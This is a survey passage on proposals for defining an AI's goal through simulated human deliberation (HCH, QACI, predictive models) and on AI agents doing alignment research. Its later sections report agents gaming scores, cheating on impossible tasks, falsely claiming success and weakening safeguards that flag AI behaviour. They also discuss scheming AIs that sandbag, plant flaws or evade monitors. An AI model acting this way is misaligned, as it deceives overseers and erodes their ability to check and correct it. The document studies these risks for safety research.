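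*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that seemingly technical choices in the definition are also moral ones. Somebody has to decide whose brain to model, at what age to start, what surroundings to provide, and how long to let the model think. Hunger, for example, makes people less generous and less able to think clearly, which is a reason to leave it out, but a person who had never been hungry might care less about those who are. If the result depends on such details, the AI could end up with a slightly wrong goal and pursue it to extremes. These choices would matter much less if the operators wanted only a proof or a research paper, which other people can check. But Christiano's definition was meant to supply the entire goal of a powerful AI, so a mistake in it might be permanent.

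A commenter objected that the person in the definition might try to predict how the AI outside would respond to each possible goal. An AI that understood this could adopt a policy that leads the person to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. Others answered that the person should ignore the AI's behaviour until they understood the problem well enough to take it into account safely.

Christiano later proposed a version that relies less on imaginary people in strange surroundings. The AI predicts the views of people living ordinary lives in a possible future, under its protection, and each person passes the decision on to someone living slightly later. These people should be easier to predict than those in strange surroundings. However, Christiano saw that people in a bad future might prefer to say it was fine, because otherwise the AI would choose a different future and they would never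 exist.

### Picking out the right person

"The simplest program that fits the record" may not be a model of the volunteer. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already pointed out that if the laws of physics are short enough, the simplest description of a person may be a description of the whole universe plus the person's place in it. That program would reproduce the record without isolating the person, so it might not be clear how to move them into a new environment. The definition could also go wrong if somebody with far greater resources were simulating the volunteer.

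In 2016, Christiano developed the second worry into an argument about the universal prior, the standard mathematical way to prefer simple explanations. The prior gives every possible computer program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so a program that is ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. Predictions are then the weighted average of what the programs consistent with the observations predict.

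Some very short programs describe universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might realise that people elsewhere make decisions with the universal prior, and want to influence those decisions. They could write out a perfect imitation of the volunteer's record in a conspicuous place in their own universe, where a short program could locate it. That program would fit all the observations. When a decision they cared about came up, they would change the output to suit themselves.

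The honest program has to specify where and when in our universe the record is, and picking out one location among 10^60 takes about 200 bits. The manipulators' program might not need these bits, because the manipulators could work out which records somebody was likely to use for an important decision. If this made their program 50 bits shorter than the honest one, it would have about 10^15 times the weight. No further data about the past could correct this, because both programs fit the data equally well.

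One proposed remedy is to build the same information into the prior, so that honest programs do not need extra code to specify the location either. Another is to penalise programs that take a long time to run, since simulating a universe until life evolves takes an enormous number of steps. A compact model of one person would then have the advantage, although the penalty would also count against simulating centuries of that person's thinking.

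The argument poses little threat to today's predictors, because none of them can search through universes. It is more serious for a goal defined with the exact universal prior. An AI that honestly tried to estimate such a goal might conclude that the manipulators determine the formula's output, and then do what they want.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano's next idea was to replace one very long life with many short ones. He published it in January 2016 and reposted it as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A person called Hugh receives a question and has a machine that answers questions. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. "HCH" stands for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano considered HCH the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though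 he acknowledged it had plenty of problems.

The number of copies grows quickly. If everyone consults five helpers and there are six levels below the first person, the total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 people. If each works for one day, together they do more than 53 years of work, but each has only that day to understand anything.

The scheme works only if people pass on smaller questions than they receive. If Hugh hands every question to the next Hugh unchanged, the copies go on forever and none of them does any work. A commenter gave the example of a mathematician who can't prove a theorem but could if he had three simpler results. He asks a separate copy of himself to prove each result. Those copies either find a proof, divide their problem again, or report that they are stuck.

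Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* sets out an early form of the idea and applies it to chess. To find out whether White can win from a given position, a player lists White's moves and asks, for each one, whether White can win from there. The questions end at checkmate, so a patient person of ordinary ability could in principle give a perfect answer. A four-year-old could not, and asking questions about political economy would not improve on the child's first guess, because the child would not know which questions to ask. The hope is that adults are above some threshold beyond which more helpers always lead to better answers.

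Nobody has shown that science can be divided up the way chess can. When a commenter asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had ten helpers and one day, Christiano guessed that they could go roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity. That would take 1.1 billion people and about three million years of combined work. The commenter replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. A helper can pass on a finished proof much more easily than the familiarity a physicist uses to judge which proofs are worth attempting. Christiano conceded that most people were less optimistic than he was.

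The definition may also allow more than one set of answers. Let J be the function that gives the machine's answers, and R(J) the answers that a person gives with the help of J. The machine reflects the person's considered judgment if J = R(J). If answers may be partly random, a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that at least one such J exists, but there may be several. In an extreme case, J could answer every question with a text that persuades whoever reads it to give the same text as their own answer, which would satisfy the equation. Christiano replied that the solution is unique if every chain of questions ends, and that otherwise somebody has to rule out the bad solutions.

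Ordinary mistakes are more likely than a text of that kind. If each of the 19,531 people has a one in a thousand chance of making an error, the chance that nobody does is about three in a billion. People can reduce the damage by asking each question three times and accepting the majority answer. If a helper's answer is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability about 3p². A person who relies on five such majorities, and makes their own mistakes with probability e, is wrong with probability about e + 15p². For e = 0.001, this probability settles at just over 0.001, however many levels there are. If e is more than about 2 percent, errors multiply from level to level. Arbital likewise describes the central question as whether error correction introduces more errors than it removes.

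Asking each question three times also raises the number of people from 19,531 to about 12 million. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but all the helpers are copies of the same person. If Hugh finds a bad argument convincing, every copy of him who sees it will too, and they will all vote the same way.

Running the copies as uploads would take a lot of computing power. At 10¹⁸ operations per second for each person, the low estimate for simple neurons, one question to the 19,531 copies would occupy all the world's AI chips for about nine hours. A question to the 1.1 billion would take around 60 years. Christiano's practical version uses a predictor, P, and defines the system as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting that same system. Developers could train it in rounds, first training P to predict how Hugh answers alone, then how he answers with the help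 of the first version, and so on. Ten levels would take about ten rounds. The system can never be more capable than P, and Christiano suspected it would be less capable.

If the practice questions were random files, almost all of them would be gibberish, and a predictor could be right 99.999 percent of the time and still fail on every question that makes sense. Arbital suggests having the predictor generate the practice questions, so that they resemble the ones people and their helpers ask.

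Of the methods still being studied, debate is the most similar to HCH. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AIs argue about an answer instead of building the whole tree of questions. One of them picks out the part it thinks is wrong, and they then argue about that part. With six levels, a human judge has to follow only one path of seven questions instead of 19,531. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) still includes debate as an active field. It lists a new form by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving, in which one AI divides a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. It also lists a sketch by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues of how a developer could use debate to argue that an AI is safe. Researchers in this field mostly want to supervise AIs that already exist, and few of them try to compute what Hugh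 would think.

### Inserting a question into the past

Tamsin Leake proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, in 2022. It points to a piece of data that a person handled, which Leake considered easier to specify than the person's mind. Before the AI does anything else, it sends a researcher a large file of random characters, called the question. The researcher thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, the answer. The AI's goal then depends on what the researcher would have answered to a different question, such as a request for a mathematical description of what humans value.

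A day is too short for such a question, so the AI imagines sending each answer back as the next question until an answer begins with an agreed phrase meaning the work is finished. A chain of 3,650 such days would amount to ten years of work by somebody who starts each day knowing nothing of the project except what is in the file. The file can contain software as well as notes. The researcher could also ask for fifty chains with different starting instructions and compare their results, or several people could take part.

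Leake and Persson wrote this out as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. They start with all computable universes, giving more weight to simpler ones. Within each universe, they look for pairs of programs, f and g. The program f separates a complete state of the world, w, into the question file, b, and everything else, t, so that f(w) = (b, t). The program g puts a different file of the same length, b′, into the same surroundings, which gives a new world g(b′, t). They then let that world run forward and look for the answer file in its future. They read the answer as a formula that scores each action the AI could take, and average the scores over all the universes and pairs of programs. The AI should choose an action with a high average score.

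Much of the mathematics keeps the definition from finding the wrong file. Two long records, one from before the question and one from after it, help identify the right world and moment. The definition gives less weight to versions of f and g that are complicated or slow, and to altered worlds that share little history with the original. If copies of the file appear in several places, it uses those closest in time, because an attacker might later copy the file to take the researcher's place. Each answer must also carry a code that takes a lot of computation to derive from the question and answer together. This makes it harder for f to produce an answer that no researcher wrote.

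These measures respond directly to the manipulated-prior argument, but Leake and Persson did not prove them sufficient. They left several parts open, including how to verify that neither f nor the AI itself is computing the code. They were also unsure how to combine the scores. With a plain average, one hypothetical researcher could in effect use their scoring to threaten the others, so Leake and Persson considered a bargaining rule instead.

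Leake argued that the AI could not manipulate the researcher because the researcher's day was over before the AI began to act. Orthogonal, the group where Leake and Persson did this work, also argued that QACI is easier than giving an AI a simple physical goal such as making diamonds. That goal requires a definition of a diamond that stays correct whatever the AI discovers about physics. A computer file that a person answered is easier to define, and if that person wanted diamonds, the AI would make them.

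QACI has a weakness that its mathematics can't remove. The real researcher's file contains only random characters, and the AI imagines the cases in which it contains a meaningful question. A researcher who found a clear question about human values in the file would therefore know at once that they were in an imagined case. People can prepare for this, but nobody can test how they would react over 3,650 days, because the only real answer is a response to random characters.

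The exact calculation, over every possible universe, would also take too much computation. The proposed answer, as with Christiano's U, is that the AI only has to guess the result and will put as much effort into accuracy as its resources allow. A detailed guess might involve simulating people who can suffer. Leake expected an AI aligned this way to care about the people in its calculations, but it might have to simulate some of them before it learned that it should care.

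QACI's biggest gap is that it defines a goal without explaining how to build an AI that pursues it. Developers shape today's models with examples and rewards, and nobody knows how to replace a trained model's aims with a formula. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) still listed QACI among the theoretical programmes that had published something that year.

### Asking for the research of a plausible future

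Language models made a less demanding scheme possible. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in a given situation. Its operators could give it the beginning of a web page dated in the 2040s, with the title of an important paper on alignment and the names of respected researchers. The model would then write the most likely continuation. To do this well, it would have to work out what those researchers might have discovered.

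The operators do not need to define a person or create a tree of copies, and the model does not need a goal. Hubinger and colleagues considered careful use of such predictors the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from large language models. They expected that training a model simply to predict would be easier than giving it almost any other aim.

The main danger is that by the 2040s AIs may write most research, and some of those AIs may be misaligned. Even an accurate predictor would then produce what a misaligned AI would write, including any hidden flaws. Asking for better work increases this risk because it makes an AI author more likely. Suppose humans write 90 percent of alignment papers in the predicted future and AIs write the rest. If one human paper in a million solves the whole problem, compared with one AI paper in a thousand, then AIs would have written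 more than 99 percent of the papers that solve it. These numbers are invented, but the effect appears whenever AIs are much better than people at what the operators ask for.

Hubinger and colleagues proposed adding details to the page that make a human author more likely, such as a date only a few years ahead or a setting in which the world has stopped developing AI. They also advised asking only for work that very capable people could plausibly have done. These precautions limit how much the scheme can achieve. A model with information about when its training data ends may also treat a page with a later date as fiction and continue it as a novelist would. This becomes more likely as the details become more unusual.

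A milder form of the manipulated-prior argument applies here. A very capable predictor might assign a high probability to being in a simulation run by a powerful AI, and so predict whatever that AI would show it next. Publishing a prediction can also change what happens. If researchers read the model's forecast of their work and follow it, many different forecasts could come true, and nothing in the training selects for a good one.

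Some evidence suggests that the text about AIs in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models on extra documents about AIs that behave well, and the share of misaligned answers in their tests fell from 45 to 9 percent. Extra documents about badly behaved AIs had the opposite effect. The tests involved small models acting as AI assistants, so they don't measure the danger that Hubinger and colleagues described, but they support the idea that a model's inference about who is speaking matters.

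The scheme fits current AIs less well than it fit those of 2023. Developers still first train a model to predict text, but they then train it extensively to complete tasks, so its answers no longer depend only on what some author would probably have written. Most people who want AIs to do alignment research now ask these models to do it directly.

### How well language models imitate a particular person

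All these schemes depend on predicting people accurately, and researchers have begun to measure how well language models do this. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which then answered survey questions as each of them. It matched about 69 percent of their answers to a long-running survey of American attitudes. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 percent of their own earlier answers, so the model was about 85 percent as accurate as they were. When given only basic facts such as age, sex and politics, it was 71 percent as accurate as they were.

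A later test was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of Americans from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were about 75 percent accurate, but so were answers generated from simple profiles based on age, income and similar facts. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

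The two results are compatible. Most people give similar answers to many questions, so a model can score well by knowing what people in general think. The correlation measures how well the model captures one person's differences from the rest. If the operators want a particular researcher's judgment because they trust that researcher more than others, they need the model to capture those differences.

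Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing expert thought. They trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. Experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer to each question from a set of five, four written by the model. They succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. On two questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. GPT-3 is now very old, and current models would probably fool more experts.

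But Dennett had written on these subjects for decades, so the model could borrow his style and known positions, whereas alignment researchers would have to reach conclusions that nobody has written down yet. A text can look just like a person's work without being what that person would have concluded, and no one can check a prediction of what somebody would think after ten years without waiting ten years.

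Small differences also accumulate. If the predicted researcher in a QACI chain went seriously off course on one day in a hundred, only about 3 percent of year-long chains would have no such day. Some of those departures would be harmless, since a different person with good judgment might do the job equally well. But as with an unfinished upload, the operators would have lost their reason for trusting the answers.

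## AI agents as alignment researchers

An AI agent can do alignment research without imitating anyone. Developers can give such an agent, which they call an automated alignment researcher, a problem, some chips and a way to measure progress. The agent proposes experiments, runs them and reports what it found, and the developers judge the results. Unlike uploads or QACI, such agents already exist, and there is evidence of how well they work.

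### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team planned first to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then to run many copies of it to work out how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

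The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Fortune magazine reported that the team never received the fifth of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised. Leike joined Anthropic, which has since run the two largest published tests of the idea.

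### A weak teacher and a strong student

The Superalignment team also left a practice problem that other researchers still use. People who supervise a superintelligence will have to correct a system smarter than they are. Researchers can't practice this directly yet, so they use a small AI model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the superintelligence. The small model answers a set of questions, making many mistakes, and researchers train the large model on those answers. Ideally, the large model learns the intended task instead of copying the mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision. In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues on the OpenAI team used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to train GPT-4, which then did nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

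The usual measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The "best possible score" is what the student achieves after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would be right 80 percent of the time if trained on correct answers. If the student reaches 65 percent after learning from the teacher, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so the PGR is 0.25. If it only matches the teacher's 60 percent, the PGR is 0.

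### Nine agents and one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026 by Wen, Qiu and three colleagues, including Leike, described AI agents working on this problem by themselves. The teacher and the student were both small models that anyone can download, so each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the student had to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

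Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, took over. Each worked in an isolated workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. A separate server held the correct answers and returned only a score. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

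That is much cheaper than uploading. The cost of a year's computing for fifty uploads at five times human speed would pay for about 90,000 of these agents working day and night. An agent could therefore be far less capable than an uploaded expert and still be better value for money.

Some of the agents' methods were complicated. One with a PGR of 0.93 looked for a pattern in the student's internal activity that seemed to separate good replies from bad ones. It gave more weight to the training examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher. It then tried small random changes to the student and moved it towards those that made it choose confidently and prefer the same reply whichever came first. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and said that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

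Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. They also did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps. When they could choose their own steps, they ran small tests of an idea before running a full experiment.

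The comparison with people was uneven. The two researchers spent a week adjusting existing methods, whereas the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The agents could also request a score as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 probably comes from choosing whatever happened to suit that test. Some agents gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not foreseen, and Anthropic disqualified those results.

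A fairer test is to apply the methods to other tasks. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code, still twice as good as the best human-tuned method. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code.

Anthropic also tried one of the ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system it uses to train its commercial models. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 in the original test, so nobody has reported trying the 0.97 method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's knowledge was too crude. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to find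 them.

A more fundamental limit is that a PGR can be calculated only if somebody has the correct answers, and nobody would have them for a superintelligence's hardest work. The agents therefore improved a score that could not be calculated in the situation the experiment represents. Their methods might still help there, but the evidence would have to come from how well the methods transfer to new tasks, and those results have been mixed so far.

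Wen and colleagues nevertheless think the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing good tests of them. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in general, developers could use it to train agents for research that is harder to score. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that what matters is when machines can choose good research directions themselves, because that was the only meaningful part people had played.

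### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic gave agents a more practical job in its next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), seeking power, leaking private information, and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

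For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, and wrote a short paper on the method before it saw any results. A monitoring AI then checked the code. The agents were not allowed to use a stronger model to produce the training examples, because the small model might then have just copied the stronger model's good behaviour. Each training run took about half an hour on a single chip.

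The score for each test was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method had closed. If a model behaved well 40 percent of the time before training and 70 percent afterwards, the method had closed half of the gap. For each failure, the agents had three to five tests to improve on. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero, so an agent could not make up for failing one test by doing very well on another.

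According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied the best methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements remained. The methods also did better than the untrained models in nearly all trials with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents difficult situations for another and a judge rates how the second AI behaves. Improving results on only one test did not produce a method that worked more widely.

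For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human proposal both scored above zero and preserved enough of the model's general abilities to qualify.

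The agents had an advantage in this comparison, and Chen and colleagues did not treat it as an equal contest. People submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Luck alone makes the best of 150 noisy scores look better than it is. Anthropic's figures for deception also need careful reading, because they compare the agents' best methods with an average human proposal. The agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, and the human proposals closed 20 percent. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed roughly 60 to 70 percent of the gap.

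In another 30 runs, the agents started from the human ideas and did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This partly answers Clark, but the agents were choosing a training method for a problem that people had already defined. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique. They were good at picking a promising idea from the literature and improving it. Much of ordinary research involves this kind of work, but starting a new field mostly requires other kinds.

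The fixes may have weakened the models' abilities, although Anthropic says they worked without doing so. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their tests were so small that they could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The selected methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of the failures. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably does not explain all ten.

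Finally, Chen and colleagues had a slightly weaker model align a stronger one, a step that any plan of this kind has to repeat. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to perfect behaviour in the Petri trials. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72 percent.

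The two models were close in ability, however, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The early version had already learned from some data about good behaviour. Petri was an independent check in the main experiments, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so no independent measure confirmed the result. Anthropic's normal training may also improve behaviour that Petri doesn't measure.

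Chen and colleagues state several other limits. A failure that is new or very rare has no test, so agents have nothing to improve. The researchers did not check whether the good behaviour would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable. The 28 participants also may not have represented the best people in the field, since researchers at leading companies would have more time and more reason to try hard.

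### How much research agents finish unaided

Anthropic chose problems that suited its agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the ordinary work of its own researchers. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished without human help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent.

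Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents managed 79 percent of the jobs that involved watching a training run for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. The direction of this bias is unclear. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

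A project is made of many such tasks. An unaided agent with a 46 percent chance of succeeding at each task would complete five in a row about 2 percent of the time. In practice, a person or an automatic test often notices a failure, and the agent tries again. This is why agents can do so well on problems with a reliable score but still need people for most large projects. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development.

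OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the agents. The choice was hypothetical, and the agents help with every kind of AI research, not just alignment.

### Why a human-level researcher might be enough

Leike has become more optimistic since leaving OpenAI. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", he accepts that aligning a superintelligence may be extremely hard, but thinks people only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Because it would work at their level and in their field, they could read and understand its work. If people can solve alignment, this AI can too, and it could work much faster.

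Leike's confidence comes partly from how Anthropic's models changed in 2025. Early that year, models trained heavily by trial and error had begun to cheat on tests and deceive people, and Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo. Later models behaved much better in automated audits, and much of the improvement came from simple changes to the training data. Some models could detect when they were being tested, but Leike judged that this explained only a small part of the improvement. He also saw research becoming automated in small steps. By the end of the year, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of its transcript reading.

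The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more careful version of the argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He adopts Leike's term "alignment MVP", from the business phrase "minimum viable product", for an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that such an AI is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build the MVP first and then use its help to build the superintelligence. Even if they could not do it on their own, they might still succeed with the MVP's help.

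This argument is sound, but it does not show that either route is feasible. MIRI's leaders think people are nowhere near solving alignment. If the best researchers would need fifty years to solve it, an AI of equal ability that works ten times as fast would need five, and other developers would have to wait during that time. Running more copies would shorten the time only if the work can be divided among them.

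OpenAI's agents succeed three times as often at one kind of research task as at another, so an AI that is "human-level" on average will be far better than people in some ways and worse in others. By the time its judgment matches that of the best experts, it may write code and arguments too quickly, and make them too complex, for those experts to follow. Leike's claim that people could read its work holds only if judgment is not the last of its abilities to reach human level.

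Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely if people meet three conditions. They have to be able to evaluate the research. They have to prevent the AI from scheming (secretly working against them) or get good research out of it even if it schemes. And they have to devote enough time, computing power and staff to the work. He thinks people could plausibly fail at any of the three.

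### Work without a score

Some types of research are harder to evaluate than others. Carlsmith starts with "number-go-up" work, where the only question is whether a measurement improved. Ordinary science is harder to judge, because people must decide whether an experiment was interesting and whether the explanation fits the data, but they have a good record of doing so. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, is harder still. It has few experiments and no proofs, so people mostly have to think about an argument and see whether it convinces them, and they have a poor record of judging arguments this way.

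Both of Anthropic's experiments were number-go-up work, in which agents try to improve a score. They show that agents can do this very well and, in the second study, that the improvement often carries over to a test the agents have not seen. They don't show whether agents can decide what to measure. Much of alignment consists of questions where that is unclear, such as whether an AI that behaves well in a thousand tests would still behave well if it had a real chance to take power.

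Carlsmith proposes starting with the research that people can check. Huge numbers of agents would do experimental work, including on better ways to evaluate research, and people would use the results to automate conceptual research. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he agreed that companies will want AIs to be good at conceptual thinking anyway, since ordinary science requires it. A drug company, for example, needs an AI that can tell a good hypothesis from a bad one. He takes some comfort from this, but points out that a drug company's mistakes are usually less serious and that its AIs may improve too late to help.

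Leike admits that his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress, but he does not think this has to stop automated research. Many areas of alignment already have a score, and in others researchers could write down what they are looking for and keep revising the criteria. Agents could make up for poor judgment by trying a great many ideas, then repeat the most interesting experiments to check the results. The April experiment supports him on the value of trying many ideas, since several directions that the researchers had expected to fail turned out to work, although discovering this required a reliable score.

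The strongest case against this view is *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (2026). They assume that the agents are honestly trying to help, and consider a chain in which each generation of AIs helps to judge whether the next is safe. At every step, people and agents have to combine a large amount of research into one estimate of the danger. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is correct.

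Safety tests written by AI agents provide much weaker evidence if they might all share the same mistake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a new AI is scheming, and agents write ten papers that each test for it in a different way. An honest AI always passes a test, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming AI has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the estimated probability of scheming to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming AI pass every one, the probability after ten passes is about 9 percent.

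Agents are likely to share more mistakes than people do, because they are copies of one model or have learned from similar data. Human science corrects itself partly because rival groups make different errors and enjoy finding each other's. A reader made this point in reply to Leike, and added that researchers make small judgments throughout a project. Whoever writes the code also decides what to plot and which odd results to mention, so people cannot simply pick out the judgments and check those.

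Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect people to miss the agents' errors. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent testing another AI might give a file a name that lets that AI tell it is being tested. People would also have a great deal to read and be under pressure to read it quickly.

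In most fields, researchers would eventually find such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. But if researchers wrongly decide that a superintelligence is safe, they may not get the chance to correct the mistake. According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate between AIs does not solve this problem, because existing versions have no good way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on each other.

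Chen and colleagues reply that their own work avoids the danger because an objective test, not a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. That is true of each fix, but a developer would still have to judge what a set of fixes implies about a more powerful AI. The August study itself shows how easily a reassuring summary can leave out a problem. Instruction-following got worse with all ten methods, yet all ten passed the check. The researchers published those figures, so anyone can look at them. But a safety assessment built on thousands of papers by agents would contain many such details, and no person could read them all.

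Developers could test some of this now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, and checking whether they reach the conclusions that turned out to be right. This would measure judgment as well as technical skill, but only on questions that people have already settled.

### Researchers who mislead their overseers

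A scheming AI would make all of this worse. It could hold back its best ideas while appearing to try, or plant a subtle flaw in an important result, so people would have to guard against errors the AI had chosen because they were hard to find. Carlsmith notes that it could also try to manipulate people or copy itself out of the company's control.

Carlsmith sees a few ways to deal with scheming. It may not arise in the AIs that developers want to use, or developers may learn to detect and prevent it. Failing that, they could try to get good research from an AI they know they cannot trust, which Carlsmith calls "quite scary". This would be easiest for work with a reliable score, because training an AI to raise the score makes it hard for the AI to hide its ability, and people can check the improvement. Conceptual work is harder because people can't tell whether an AI is holding back or has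 no good ideas.

The experiments give a rough idea of how agents behave today. In the August study, a monitor found attempts at cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent), none of them among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. This is encouraging, but Anthropic points out that the monitor relied on the agents writing down their intentions as they reasoned, which future models may not do. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

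Agents cheat more when they cannot succeed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of attempts at impossible programming tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent. Nobody knows which alignment problems are impossible, so agents may often face impossible tasks. If agents ran 100,000 experiments and cheated in 2.4 percent of them, even a monitor that caught 99 percent of the cheating would miss 24 cases.

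The agents were optimizing for a better score rather than seeking power, so none of this is scheming in Carlsmith's sense. But according to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AIs. An agent that isn't scheming can still make its overseers' work harder if the safeguards get in the way of its task. Any company that lets agents do alignment research must either let them work on the systems that monitor them or leave that work to people.

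### The race between safety and capabilities

The same agents can also make AI more powerful. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, a talk he gave at Anthropic. In one, AIs speed up the research that makes AIs more capable. In the other, they speed up safety work, which includes alignment research, assessing risks and helping institutions coordinate. He considers it a recipe for disaster if the first loop runs at full speed while slow and scarce human researchers do all the safety work.

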